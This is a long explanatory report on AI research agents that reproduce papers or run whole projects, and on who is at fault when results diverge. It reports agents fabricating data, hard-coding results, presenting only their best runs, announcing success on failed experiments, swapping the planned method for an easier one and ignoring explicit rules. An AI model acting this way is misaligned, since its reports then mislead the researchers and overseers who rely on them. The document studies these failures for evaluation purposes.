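4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts. The claim can be verified, or the mismatch can be in the data, the experiment or the result. The last two verdicts cover claims it can't check, because there is no relevant code or too little evidence.

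If a claim has several problems, the system records the earliest one. A result from the wrong dataset therefore counts as a data problem even if the agent also copied the number incorrectly.

The researchers applied this system to 6,978 claims in 144 papers. It verified half of the claims, could not check 28.8%, and found a mismatch in 21.2%. The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

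| Source | Verified | Could not check | Mismatch | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers have a low rate of mismatched claims partly because the system couldn't check more than two thirds of their claims. Humans also helped write these papers, so the agents may not be responsible for every mismatch. FARS, the most recent system, has by far the best record, which suggests that the 21.2% average is a poor guide to current systems.

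Many of the mismatches may be ordinary mistakes. Of the experiment mismatches, 24.0% involve incorrect formulas or metrics, and 18.8% involve steps that differ from the paper's description. But 44.6% of the experiment mismatches involve simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment, and 64.6% of the data mismatches involve made-up data in place of real data. These two kinds of substitution account for about 590 claims, or 40% of all the mismatches.

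One conference paper reports that 85.5% of attempts reached the goal, but its evaluation script doesn't measure any attempts. The script adds random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Another paper reports an advantage over rival methods on real datasets, but the scores are hard-coded beside a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". The paper should have disclosed this and did not.

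Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 mismatches that the system found in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. But the system missed some mismatches. A version that used Codex reported more false mismatches on the same papers but also found 270 confirmed ones, so the 21.2% is probably too low for these papers. AI reviewers at the conference, which mainly read the text, missed over 85% of the mismatches that Chen and colleagues detected.

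### Reporting only the best run

A report can mislead even if every number in it is real and the code matches the paper. Suppose an agent trains the same model ten times, changing only the random starting point, and reports the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the method will seem better than it is.

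Agents did something close to this in InnovationEval, a test that the research institute Epoch AI published in October 2026. As *Beyond fabrication* summarizes it, the agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. When the evaluators removed selection that went beyond the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

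A false report is stronger evidence that an agent failed to disclose a departure when the transcripts support it. The transcripts don't establish that the agents meant to deceive anyone, since an agent can know that it picked the best run without recognizing that this makes the comparison unfair. A human can catch the problem by comparing the number of training runs in the logs with the number in the plan.

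### Agents that correct themselves

Agents also disclose changes and withdraw claims without first being caught. In RECLAIM's successful runs, agents that patched the original code disclosed the patch and showed that it did not affect the measured result. Agents may have been more careful in these runs than in the unsuccessful ones.

Times Higher Education reported on a study of 936 agents that worked in shared online laboratories for 12 weeks and published 936 papers. The agents often retracted mistaken claims in public before publication, and reported negative findings as often as positive ones. One posted an "important correction to my own headline" and said the correction should not wait until the end of the project. But when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code. Running the code revealed flaws that text-only reviews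 had missed.

The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are also encouraging. The researchers reviewed the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims, then dropped them in favour of negative results. But the same agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek an automated review, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. An agent can report its findings honestly and still follow instructions poorly, so a human has to check the two separately.

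Self-correction seems to work best when an agent compares what its program did with what the program was supposed to do. In *Organon* (2026), an agent revised programs over many rounds, and in every run it corrected its own tools or revisions at least once. In one run, a check for lost progress never raised an alarm because it counted any legal output as a completed solution. The agent fixed the check and then found that a new version of the program had lost twelve solutions that the previous version had completed.

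## When a reproduction fails, is the paper or the agent at fault?

An agent can follow a paper carefully, report everything it did, and still get a different number from the published one. The agent isn't necessarily at fault, because the difference has at least five possible causes.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the text | The paper omits a setting, and the agent picks another value | Competent readers make different choices from the same text |
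| Error in the paper | A theorem is false, or a table has a typing error | The authors' own code misses the published number, or the authors confirm the error |
| Difference between paper and code | The text describes one loss function, and the authors ran another | Following the text and running the code give different results |
| Random variation | An unlucky starting point lowers the accuracy | Repeated runs of one program cover both numbers |
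| Agent's mistake | The agent uses the wrong dataset | The agent's code contradicts a clear statement in the text |

Random variation can make even a perfect reproduction fail, and its effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If two teams each train the model once in exactly the same way, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about one point. With a tolerance of one point, almost a third of perfect reproductions would count as failures. Some of the 76 faithful RECLAIM runs that landed outside tolerance may have done so for this reason.

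### How often do people succeed?

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 of them (64%). An agent that fails on a third of papers may therefore be doing no worse than a capable human, although Raff's papers are older than those in today's benchmarks, most of which set tight time limits.

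Raff also wrote to some of the authors. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. A difference between 85% and 4% is hard to explain only by supposing that authors who reply also write clearer papers. If the replies did help, many of the failures were due to missing information rather than a lack of skill.

Still, one person made all the attempts and explained the failures from memory, so the record doesn't show whether a failure came from an unclear paper or from a gap in that person's knowledge.

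### Papers with results known to be reproducible

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., April 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether the paper or the agent is at fault. It used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible from the authors' code and data. If an agent gets a different number, the reason can't be that the published number was made up or that the original code doesn't run, though that code may still contain mistakes. Most of the results are regressions on fixed data, so chance also plays a much smaller part than in training a neural network.

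The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model reads the paper and writes a structured description of its methods, including the data filters, variables and regression formulas. It leaves out the results and prepares an empty copy of each table.
2. The agent receives the description, the empty tables and the original data, but not the paper or its code. It writes a Python script for each table and fills in the cells.
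3. A program compares each cell with the original. An A means a difference of less than 2%, a B less than 20%, a C less than 40% and a D less than 60%. Larger differences and wrong signs get an E, and missing values get an F.
4. For tables graded below B, GPT-5.4 compares the agent's script with the authors' code and traces each divergence to its source.

The researchers hid the results because agents in early trials often copied them. They also checked which files each agent had opened and whether its scripts contained typed-in answers.

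The last task is to trace the failure back from the agent's script through the description and the paper to the authors' code. If the code contains a step that the paper omits, the paper is at fault. If the paper includes the step but the description omits it, the model that wrote the description is at fault. If the description includes the step but the script does something else, the agent is at fault.

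### How close the agents came

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Between 75% and 91% of the agents' regression coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, over 80% of coefficients fell inside the original 95% confidence interval. The strongest agents matched more than 40% of coefficients exactly after rounding.

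These percentages exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce. Depending on the agent, 10% to 34% of all table cells had no usable value. Falling within the confidence interval is also a lenient standard when the data are the same. For a coefficient of 0.0515 with a standard error of 0.0147, any value from about 0.023 to 0.080 would pass. Under the stricter letter grades, no agent averaged an A or B on more than about 63% of papers.

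The researchers looked informally at the largest differences and found that most came from units that the comparison program had not accounted for, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the dataset, rather than from a fault in the paper or the agent.

### Who got the blame?

Divergences most often came from the paper, usually because it left something out, and next most often from the agent. Most of the rest came from missing data and errors in the methods description.

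One paper did not explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code assumed that the Democrats were party 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed that they were party 200. The omission hurt only Claude's results, so a count of mismatches blamed on papers depends partly on how well agents guess. A good guess may also hide a gap from the writer, unless the agent reports that it had to choose.

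Human reviewers checked 53 of the divergences, all from four short papers. They agreed that 49 were real and meaningful but confirmed the stated source for only 33 of those. They confirmed 11 of the 13 labels that attributed the divergence to the agent but only 19 of the 29 that attributed it to the paper, mostly because they were unsure about the paper. A second reviewer looked at 27 of the cases and agreed with the first about the source in only 13.

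The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 repeat the attribution for 334 divergences from a subset of the papers. The table shows the percentage that each model attributed to the agent.

| Agent | Divergences | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 50 | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 44 | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 56 | 23.2% | 41.1% |
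| GPT-5.4, Codex | 31 | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | 39 | 35.9% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 48 | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 66 | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| All | 334 | 32.6% | 44.6% |

Both judges attributed less than half of the divergences to the agent overall, but they disagreed on more than one in five. Claude attributed more divergences to the agent than GPT-5.4 did, by similar margins for GPT agents and other agents, so there is no clear sign that GPT-5.4 favored GPT agents.

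The scaffold greatly affected how many mistakes the agent made. The same model made 8 mistakes in OpenCode and 33 in mini-SWE-agent, as judged by GPT-5.4. Divergences with other causes were more common in OpenCode (42, versus 33 in mini-SWE-agent). A better agent apparently reduces its own errors faster than it overcomes gaps in the text, although this subset is small.

A single attribution of fault can be unreliable. In one case, a political science paper uses a special R routine to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and all seven agents replaced it with a simpler calculation. GPT-5.4 attributed the substitution by Claude's agent to the agent, for contradicting the methods description, but attributed the same kind of substitution by the other six to the paper. All seven had the same description, and its only source was the paper, so if the description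 specified the routine, the paper can hardly have left it out.

### The same agent, a second time

Kohler and colleagues also ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. The grades were fairly stable, with over 80% of tables staying within one grade, but the individual numbers were not. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs of the same agent, the numbers differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

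A regression on fixed data produces the same result each time, so most of this variation probably comes from the agent making different choices from the same description. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence against a paper, and a single success doesn't establish that the description was clear.

### A correction that the agents had read

Only one of 12 defensible analyses matched the published value for how far old stars spread around the galaxy's centre, and no single cause explains the mismatches. Wang and colleagues first found that the paper's description was incomplete. The stated selection rule gave them nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000. The original team may have applied further filters or used another version of the data.

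The agents also failed to connect the paper's parallax correction with this calculation. Parallax is the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun, and the paper gives the correction as +0.02 milliarcseconds. Distance in kiloparsecs is roughly 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds, so a star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of 0.125. If the telescope's value is too low by 0.02, the star seems to be 1/0.105, or 9.5 kiloparsecs away, which is 1.5 kiloparsecs too far.

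Wang and colleagues suggest that an experienced astronomer might have found the connection obvious. That is plausible, but they did not give an astronomer the same task. The connection was also easy to miss because the paper did not repeat the correction as a step in the calculation.

The one analysis that matched the published value isn't strong evidence of what the original team did. If 12 answers were evenly spread between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs, almost any value in that range would be within about 0.06 kiloparsecs of one of them.

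Wang and colleagues then had agents look for gaps in 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and a human expert reviewed the findings. In 11 papers, at least one gap left the paper without a single clear route from the data to the result. For example, one paper gives the number of simulated universes as 330, 1,000 and 200 in different places. But some suspected gaps may be the agents' reading errors. In one case, the software that extracted the text turned what was probably 1024³ into "1,0243". The study's September 2026 version has placeholders where the names of the models and the number of runs should be.

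### When the paper and its code disagree

An agent can also miss the published number because it followed the text exactly and the authors' code did something else. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 such discrepancies from 72 papers, mostly in AI. The discrepancies come from public complaints about code on GitHub and from published reproduction attempts. They exclude ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change, and trivial engineering details.

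They distinguish three types:

- The code uses different logic from the text (55% of the cases).
- The code contains an important step that the paper doesn't mention.
- The paper describes a step that is missing from the code.

In one case, the paper describes a layer that multiplies a signal f by a learned number σ and adds another learned number μ, giving σf + μ. The paper's code first passes σ and μ through a function that maps them to values between 0 and 1. With σ = 3, the layer in the text multiplies the signal by 3, while the layer in the code multiplies it by 0.95. An agent that follows the text therefore builds a layer that can amplify the signal, which the layer in the code can't do. If the results differ, the agent scores lower on result match even though it followed the text exactly.

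Language models miss many of these discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the papers and code, and the two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of them. Steps missing from the paper were especially hard to spot. Newer models may do better.

Since the 92 cases come from complaints and known problems, they don't show how common discrepancies are. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers and could retrieve code for 87. Their auditing agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. Machine learning researchers checked 120 of them and judged 10% wrong or trivial. Many of the discrepancies are missing code rather than contradictions, but papers and their code seem to disagree often enough to explain a fair number of failed reproductions.

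Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authority on what researchers did and the paper should explain why they did it. That makes sense for finished work, but with a new plan the text has to be the authority, because a human approved it before any code existed.

### The ICML 2026 challenge

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face invited volunteers to have their coding agents try to reproduce papers accepted to that year's ICML conference (*ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Volunteers chose a paper and published a logbook of experiments, simplifications, failures and results. An automated judge then graded each claim. In 19 days, 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, according to Abid in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

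The judge accepted at least one reproduced claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Many inconclusive cases involved missing code or data, or tests on too small a scale.

A reduced-scale run that misses the published number is weak evidence against a paper. Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, has rules that can limit unfair blame in such cases. It allows a reduced-scale run only if the real experiment is unavailable or infeasible. The agent must label the run as a toy, explain what prevented the full experiment, and not present it as a full reproduction.

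Hugging Face's (2026) scoring rules gave two points per claim for a full reproduction or a full falsification, and one for a toy reproduction. Agents therefore had no incentive to force agreement with the paper, but a mistaken falsification could also earn points if the judge accepted it. A run could count as full even if the agent replaced the paper's language model with a similar one, as long as the agent documented the change and the model was not the paper's contribution. This kept costs down, but a claim might then fail because of the replacement.

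An unnamed commenter on a post by ProCreations, the leaderboard runner-up, analyzed one of the conflicts. A mathematical result in one paper was supposed to hold for parameter values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested exactly 2/3, found that the result failed there, and received a verdict of "falsified". Another team's agent tested values from 0.1 to 0.5, where the result held. It also saw a failure at 0.66 but dismissed it as slow convergence, and its logbook received a verdict of "verified".

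The judge graded each logbook on the evidence in it, so each verdict was reasonable given that evidence, but they can't both be right about the paper. The test at 2/3 was the better one, because a claim that includes an endpoint has to hold there. Someone who read only the second verdict would not know that anyone had tested that endpoint.

Abid reports that reviewers overturned some of the claimed falsifications. Others correctly identified problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the loss function in a paper's theory and the one in its code. In another case, short experiments had missed counterexamples that appeared only after a long time. Several papers' authors confirmed the problems and began to correct them.

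A second large review of ICML papers reported much worse results. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how SAI, an organization co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to reproduce the conference's most highly rated papers. Only eight of the 105 completed reproductions confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims. Huxiu presents this as a crisis of credibility and lists missing files, broken dependencies and code that would not run.

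Missing files are the paper's fault, but when code doesn't run, the agent may be at fault. Early agents on CORE-Bench failed most of the hard tasks even though humans had confirmed that every paper's code worked. Without a human attempt at the same papers, it is hard to know how much of SAI's result is the papers' fault.

### Finding out who is at fault

If the authors have released their code, the easiest check is to run it unchanged on the machine the agent used. If the code also misses the published number, we learn little about the agent from its own miss. If the code reaches the number, the result is attainable on that hardware, and the agent's miss could still be due to the paper's text, random variation or the agent itself.

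To tell whether the text or the agent is at fault, a human would have to attempt the reproduction with the same text, hardware and time limit. If the human succeeds, the text was sufficient and the agent is probably at fault. If several humans get stuck at the same point as the agent, the text probably has a gap. One human's failure isn't enough evidence of a gap, as Raff's record shows. This check is also expensive. According to Huxiu, SAI put the median cost of fully reproducing one paper at about $8,900, and at more than $100,000 for 17 papers.

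Repeated runs take fewer resources and can be done in two ways. Rerunning the agent's finished script with different random seeds measures random variation, while giving the paper to a fresh copy of the agent measures how much the agent's choices vary. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, all 12 runs on four papers passed a check that the work was complete, but repeated runs differed in how closely their numbers matched the original paper's.

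If fresh attempts keep making different choices at the same step, the paper probably doesn't fully specify that step. Agreement between attempts is harder to interpret, because agents can share a limitation. For example, the seven agents that replaced the R routine all had to write in Python, and may have lacked a ready-made Python version of the routine.

The most direct way to find out whether a paper left out a necessary detail is to ask its authors. PaperBench did this in advance and put the answers in its addendum. After a failure, a researcher could run the agent several more times with the missing detail and several times without it. If only the runs with the detail match the paper, the gap caused the failure. This would be a cleaner test than Raff's, because his depended on which authors chose to reply.

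Authors can also settle whether the paper is wrong. They have an interest in defending it, so there is little reason to doubt them when they confirm an error, as some did after the ICML challenge. If they blame the agent, it is worth asking them for the exact command that produces the published number.

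## What happens to the plan when an AI-scientist system runs a whole project?

When an agent reproduces a paper, the paper's text doesn't change, so anyone can go back to it and check what the agent should have done. In an AI-scientist system, one or more agents take a research idea through experiments to a written paper, and the plan changes form along the way, from an idea to hypotheses, then code, results and a manuscript. Each stage relies mostly on the previous stage's output, so a requirement that is lost early may never come back.

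The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced in 2024, is one of the best-known systems of this kind. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). The user supplies a research goal, a working Python experiment and a few seed ideas. The system adds ideas and searches a literature database to check whether they are new. For each idea, a coding assistant called Aider then revises the user's script up to five times. Finally, the system writes a paper about the results and reviews it.

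Beel and colleagues gave The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, a small program that predicts film ratings, along with the goal of reducing the energy such programs use. The system tried to carry out 12 ideas, two from the researchers and ten of its own. Five experiments never ran because the system couldn't fix its coding errors, and it often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. Some of the experiments that did run were misleading.

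### How four settings became one

One of the researchers' two ideas was a variation on cross-validation, a standard way to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. In k-fold cross-validation, a program splits the data into k parts and trains the model k times, each time holding back a different part for testing. More folds take more computing. The variation, called e-fold cross-validation, saves energy by adjusting the number of folds, e, instead of fixing it in advance. The idea lost something at almost every stage:

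1. The seed idea asked for a method that chooses e intelligently or adjusts it, while keeping the estimate reliable.
2. The AI Scientist set out to test e = 2, 3, 4 and 5. This was arguably narrower already, since testing a fixed list of values doesn't show that a program can choose the right one.
3. Aider added 818 characters to the script in its first revision. The resulting code kept e at 2, so the experiment covered one of the four settings.
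4. The length of the script did not change in any of the four remaining revisions, so Aider probably never touched the error.
5. The system did not rerun ordinary k-fold cross-validation as a baseline. Its results made the new method look better than the old one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible, because e-fold cross-validation can save energy but can't perform better.
6. The manuscript still described the test of several settings, according to Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. Beel and colleagues don't mention this in their own account, so it is less certain than the other steps.
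7. The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting the paper, as it did with all seven papers the system wrote, but it found none of the serious flaws. One of its common complaints was that the research used a single small dataset, which was the researchers' choice.

A human who had asked for four settings could have found the problem by checking for four sets of results. The built-in reviewer was unlikely to find it because it works from the paper's text and can't interpret figures or tables.

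A project's goal can get lost in the same way. Another of the seven papers claimed an energy-efficient algorithm, but training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115 and memory use had gone up. The paper did not discuss whether the one-second difference was meaningful. Its other evidence was that the model was more accurate, although the task had not asked for better accuracy.

### Where a plan can get lost

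In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a system they built from six agents that share a folder of files. One agent writes up the idea, another turns it into hypotheses, and a third writes a detailed plan. Claude Code then writes and runs the experiment. A fourth agent checks whether the experiment tested the hypotheses, and a fifth can send the project back to an earlier stage. The last agent outlines the paper, and Claude Code writes it.

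Every file stays in the folder, so the original idea is always available, but Trehan and Chopra's agents often didn't open the right file and act on it.

| Handover | What should carry over | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to plan | Known risks | The idea file listed heavy computation as a risk, but the plan allowed six hours on one graphics card |
| Plan to code | Settings for the baselines | The coding agent made up its own settings |
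| Code to runs | The full experiment | The agent ran a "sample" or "test" mode |
| Runs to evaluation | Raw logs | The evaluating agent relied on summary reports and overlooked clear failures |
| Results to paper | The original idea and hypotheses | The agent used recent files, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation |

The researchers tried the system on four ideas, and three attempts failed. The fourth, about detecting efforts to get around a language model's safety training, led to a paper that was one of 48 accepted by the Agents4Science conference from 254 valid submissions.

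Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring problems. Agents defaulted to software and datasets common in their training data, replaced difficult steps with easier ones, forgot earlier decisions, and announced success when an experiment had clearly failed. The other two were a lack of specialist knowledge and poor experimental design, which affect the quality of a plan more than whether an agent follows it.

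These are observations from four projects, with no counts of how often each problem occurred. The models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also several generations old. The account is still useful because it shows how a departure from the plan develops over a project.

### Implementation drift

Trehan and Chopra call the replacement of difficult steps "implementation drift" and list it as a main cause of all three failures. The clearest example comes from a project on world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. The idea was to combine a world model that allows for chance with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. The two would train together so the world model became most accurate where the planner needed it.

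1. Claude Code wrote the combined system, but it got the mathematics of one update wrong and the program crashed.
2. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, while the training program sent it many at once. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps.
3. The cloud service's time limits cut the runs short. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error to fix by changing the method.
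4. It dropped the tree search and rewrote the training script around an actor-critic approach, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It explained that this kept the idea of joint training and was far more efficient.
5. The evaluating agent noticed. It reported that the system's name, which still referred to tree search, was a misnomer, and that the change was a significant deviation that the researchers should document.

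Claude Code's explanation was partly true, since some joint training survived, but the tree search was half of the idea.

The plan was partly at fault. An expert whom Trehan and Chopra consulted had warned that the experiment would need a lot of computation, and the plan's search depth of 50,000 added to it. The researchers consider the experiment infeasible within its time limit. No agent could have followed this plan as written, so the best response would have been to stop and report the problem.

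The experiment would have been uninformative even if the agent had implemented it perfectly. It used FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole. Both the new system and the baseline avoided the holes almost every time, which left no room for a difference between them. The agent also ran the experiment with only one random seed.

In the other projects, drift from the plan sometimes had causes other than a time limit. In one, the agent responded to an error in the baseline with a series of simplifications instead of looking for the cause. In another, the agent had to fit a complex program into a single file, and its notes described the result as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation" of the plan. Anyone who read that note would at least know the code was a rough prototype.

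### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026, tested newer models on longer projects. The researchers took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days to answer each one. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as a study it can't see. In both main runs, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for graphics cards.

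One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. Researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the results on a six-point scale, giving the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the detector paper a 1 (strong reject).

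Most of their criticisms are about the agents' judgement. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The personality agent picked five traits by hand and measured them partly by counting words typical of each trait. When automated reviewers objected to the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

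A detailed plan would have settled most of these choices. The researchers also report that the agents acknowledged explicit rules early on and then ignored them. This is more worrying, because following a rule takes much less judgement than making those choices.

- **Exploration time:** The agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing. The personality agent scheduled 42 hours and settled on a method after five. The detector agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.
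- **Reviews:** Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest automated review tool available to it. Only one of the two agents used it.
- **Length:** The limit was nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth. Both abstracts were too long as well.

The evidence on exploration time is the weakest of the three. The rule let a second agent end the exploration early if it judged the exploration sufficient, so an early finish didn't necessarily break the rule. The page limit is the clearest case because it needs no interpretation, an agent can check it in seconds, and a conference can reject a paper without review for exceeding it.

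To test whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Its experiments were also too small, and it contributed no new method. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, and delivered a draft with badly formatted figures and no appendices. The Opus agents had left more than half of their money unspent. The researchers don't mention this agent ignoring any rules, and its scaffold had it reread the instructions on every turn. The rereading may have helped, but one run with a different model is very weak evidence.

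The researchers disclose several limits. The study covers two questions and five runs, including two early trials. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The researchers had to interpret long logs, and two of them acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research.

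Most of these limits affect the verdict on the papers' quality more than the finding about rules, because a biased reviewer might undervalue an idea but wouldn't change a paper's page count. Two papers are still too few to show how often agents break such rules, and newer models may do better.

### Papers that passed automated review

An automated review can accept a paper whose claims lack support. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) turned eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers into specifications and gave them to six AI-scientist systems. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight manuscripts were shorter than the three-page minimum. Three automated reviewers assessed the remaining 37, and ten were accepted.

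Three human reviewers with research experience in machine learning then reviewed each of those ten papers. They flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The share of papers with such claims could be different, since each paper had several reviews. The humans' overall ratings correlated only weakly with the automated ones (r = 0.29), although ten papers are too few to measure this well.

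The results for individual systems show how little a manuscript can reveal about the work behind it. Human reviewers flagged claims in 33% of their reviews of papers by CycleResearcher, the lowest rate of the four systems with accepted papers. But CycleResearcher only writes text, so any experimental results in its papers can't have come from experiments it ran. Gaddipati and colleagues assessed the manuscripts without validating the experiments, and a well-written account of an experiment that never happened may look more credible than an honest account of a messy one.

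Part of the plan could also be lost before a system started work. The specifications included an experimental design, but some systems' input has no place for one, so they can hardly follow it. One version of The AI Scientist takes a title, keywords and an abstract, while a system called AI Researcher takes a research question and a list of references. The first produced the papers most similar in wording to the originals, and the second produced the least similar. Gaddipati and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much information each system received.

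Most of these systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, so the 59% figure is a poor guide to newer systems such as FARS, which had few mismatches in the FABSCORE study.

### Why does an agent drift from the plan?

Lost context is the most obvious explanation. Trehan and Chopra saw it when their agents forgot settings and incorrectly called functions they had written earlier. Rasheed and colleagues explain the cross-validation case the same way, saying that the system lost track of the planned settings and later revisions of the code tested only one of them.

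That explanation doesn't fit the revision history very well. Aider made all of its net additions to the script in the first round, so the error was probably there before much context had built up. A simple coding mistake that nobody checked seems more likely.

The shadow evaluations give another reason to doubt that lost context is the main cause. A software bug forced OpenClaw to restart the agent's session 14 times in the detector project and five times in the personality project, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure. The comparison is crude because the projects differed and both agents also lost context through ordinary compaction. But if lost context were the main cause, the agent with almost three times as many restarts should probably have done worse.

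Sometimes an agent remembers the plan but departs from it because it conflicts with another goal. Claude Code dropped the tree search because the specified method would not finish within the time limit. It still kept track of what the project was about and argued that the new version preserved the core idea. Rasheed and colleagues argue that AI-scientist systems generally favour completing a manuscript over testing the stated objective. They cite a benchmark in which 12 models broke explicit constraints while pursuing a performance target, at rates from 1.3% to 71.4%, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal.

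An agent can also depart from its instructions out of habit. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the agent kept installing an outdated version of the card game Hanabi, although its instructions specified an alternative. When an unrelated error occurred, it concluded that the alternative was the cause and switched back. The agent had nothing to gain from this, and the researchers attribute it to the older software's prominence in the training data.

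A missing check lets the first departure from the plan carry over into later stages, though it doesn't cause that departure. *Agon* (2026), a paper about a large automated research system, describes experiments that continued with a different method from the planned one. Nobody could see the discrepancy without comparing the code with the plan. The system also collected baseline data under one procedure and data for the other models under another, then compared the results as if the conditions had been the same.

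Adding a reviewer helps only if it compares the right things. The reviewing agent in the shadow evaluations saw the finished paper and a conference review form. It rightly never recommended acceptance, but its job was to judge the paper, not to enforce the rules. Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewers that see more of the project often work from the same evidence as the writer. These reviewers may only confirm that the paper is consistent with a flawed experiment.

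More specific checks worked better. Trehan and Chopra instructed their evaluating agent to assess whether the code implemented the hypothesis, and it caught the missing tree search. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent had instructions to double-check the work of its subagents, the helpers it assigns to separate tasks. The researchers found five cases where a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

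### What the logs can show

Logs help separate these explanations because they record the order of events. If the scaffold removed an instruction from the model's context before the agent violated it, lost context is a likely cause. If the instruction was still there and the agent wrote that following it would take too long, a competing goal is more likely, although the stated reason may not be the real one. The log also shows whether anyone compared the work with the plan afterwards.

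Reading only the agent's transcript misses many failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* collected 800 research runs, some of which ended in reports that described methods the agent had never run. On 50 runs that human experts had labelled, a language model that read the transcript in one pass found 63.5% of the failures. A reviewing agent that could also inspect the code, data and logs found 80.7%, and fewer of its findings were wrong. The reviewing agent also followed a more detailed procedure, so access to the files may not account for the whole improvement.

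Logs are less useful for deciding whether a failure comes from the model or the scaffold. The same study attributes its agents' failures to the models, because the same patterns occurred in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

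Researchers could test the causes more directly by restarting a run that drifted from the plan many times from just before the departure, with one thing changed. Some copies would get the original instruction again, some would get a longer time limit, and some would have to pass a check against the plan before continuing. If repeating the instruction prevented most of the departures, lost context would be the best explanation. If only the longer time limit helped, the agent had probably remembered the plan and abandoned it to finish on time.

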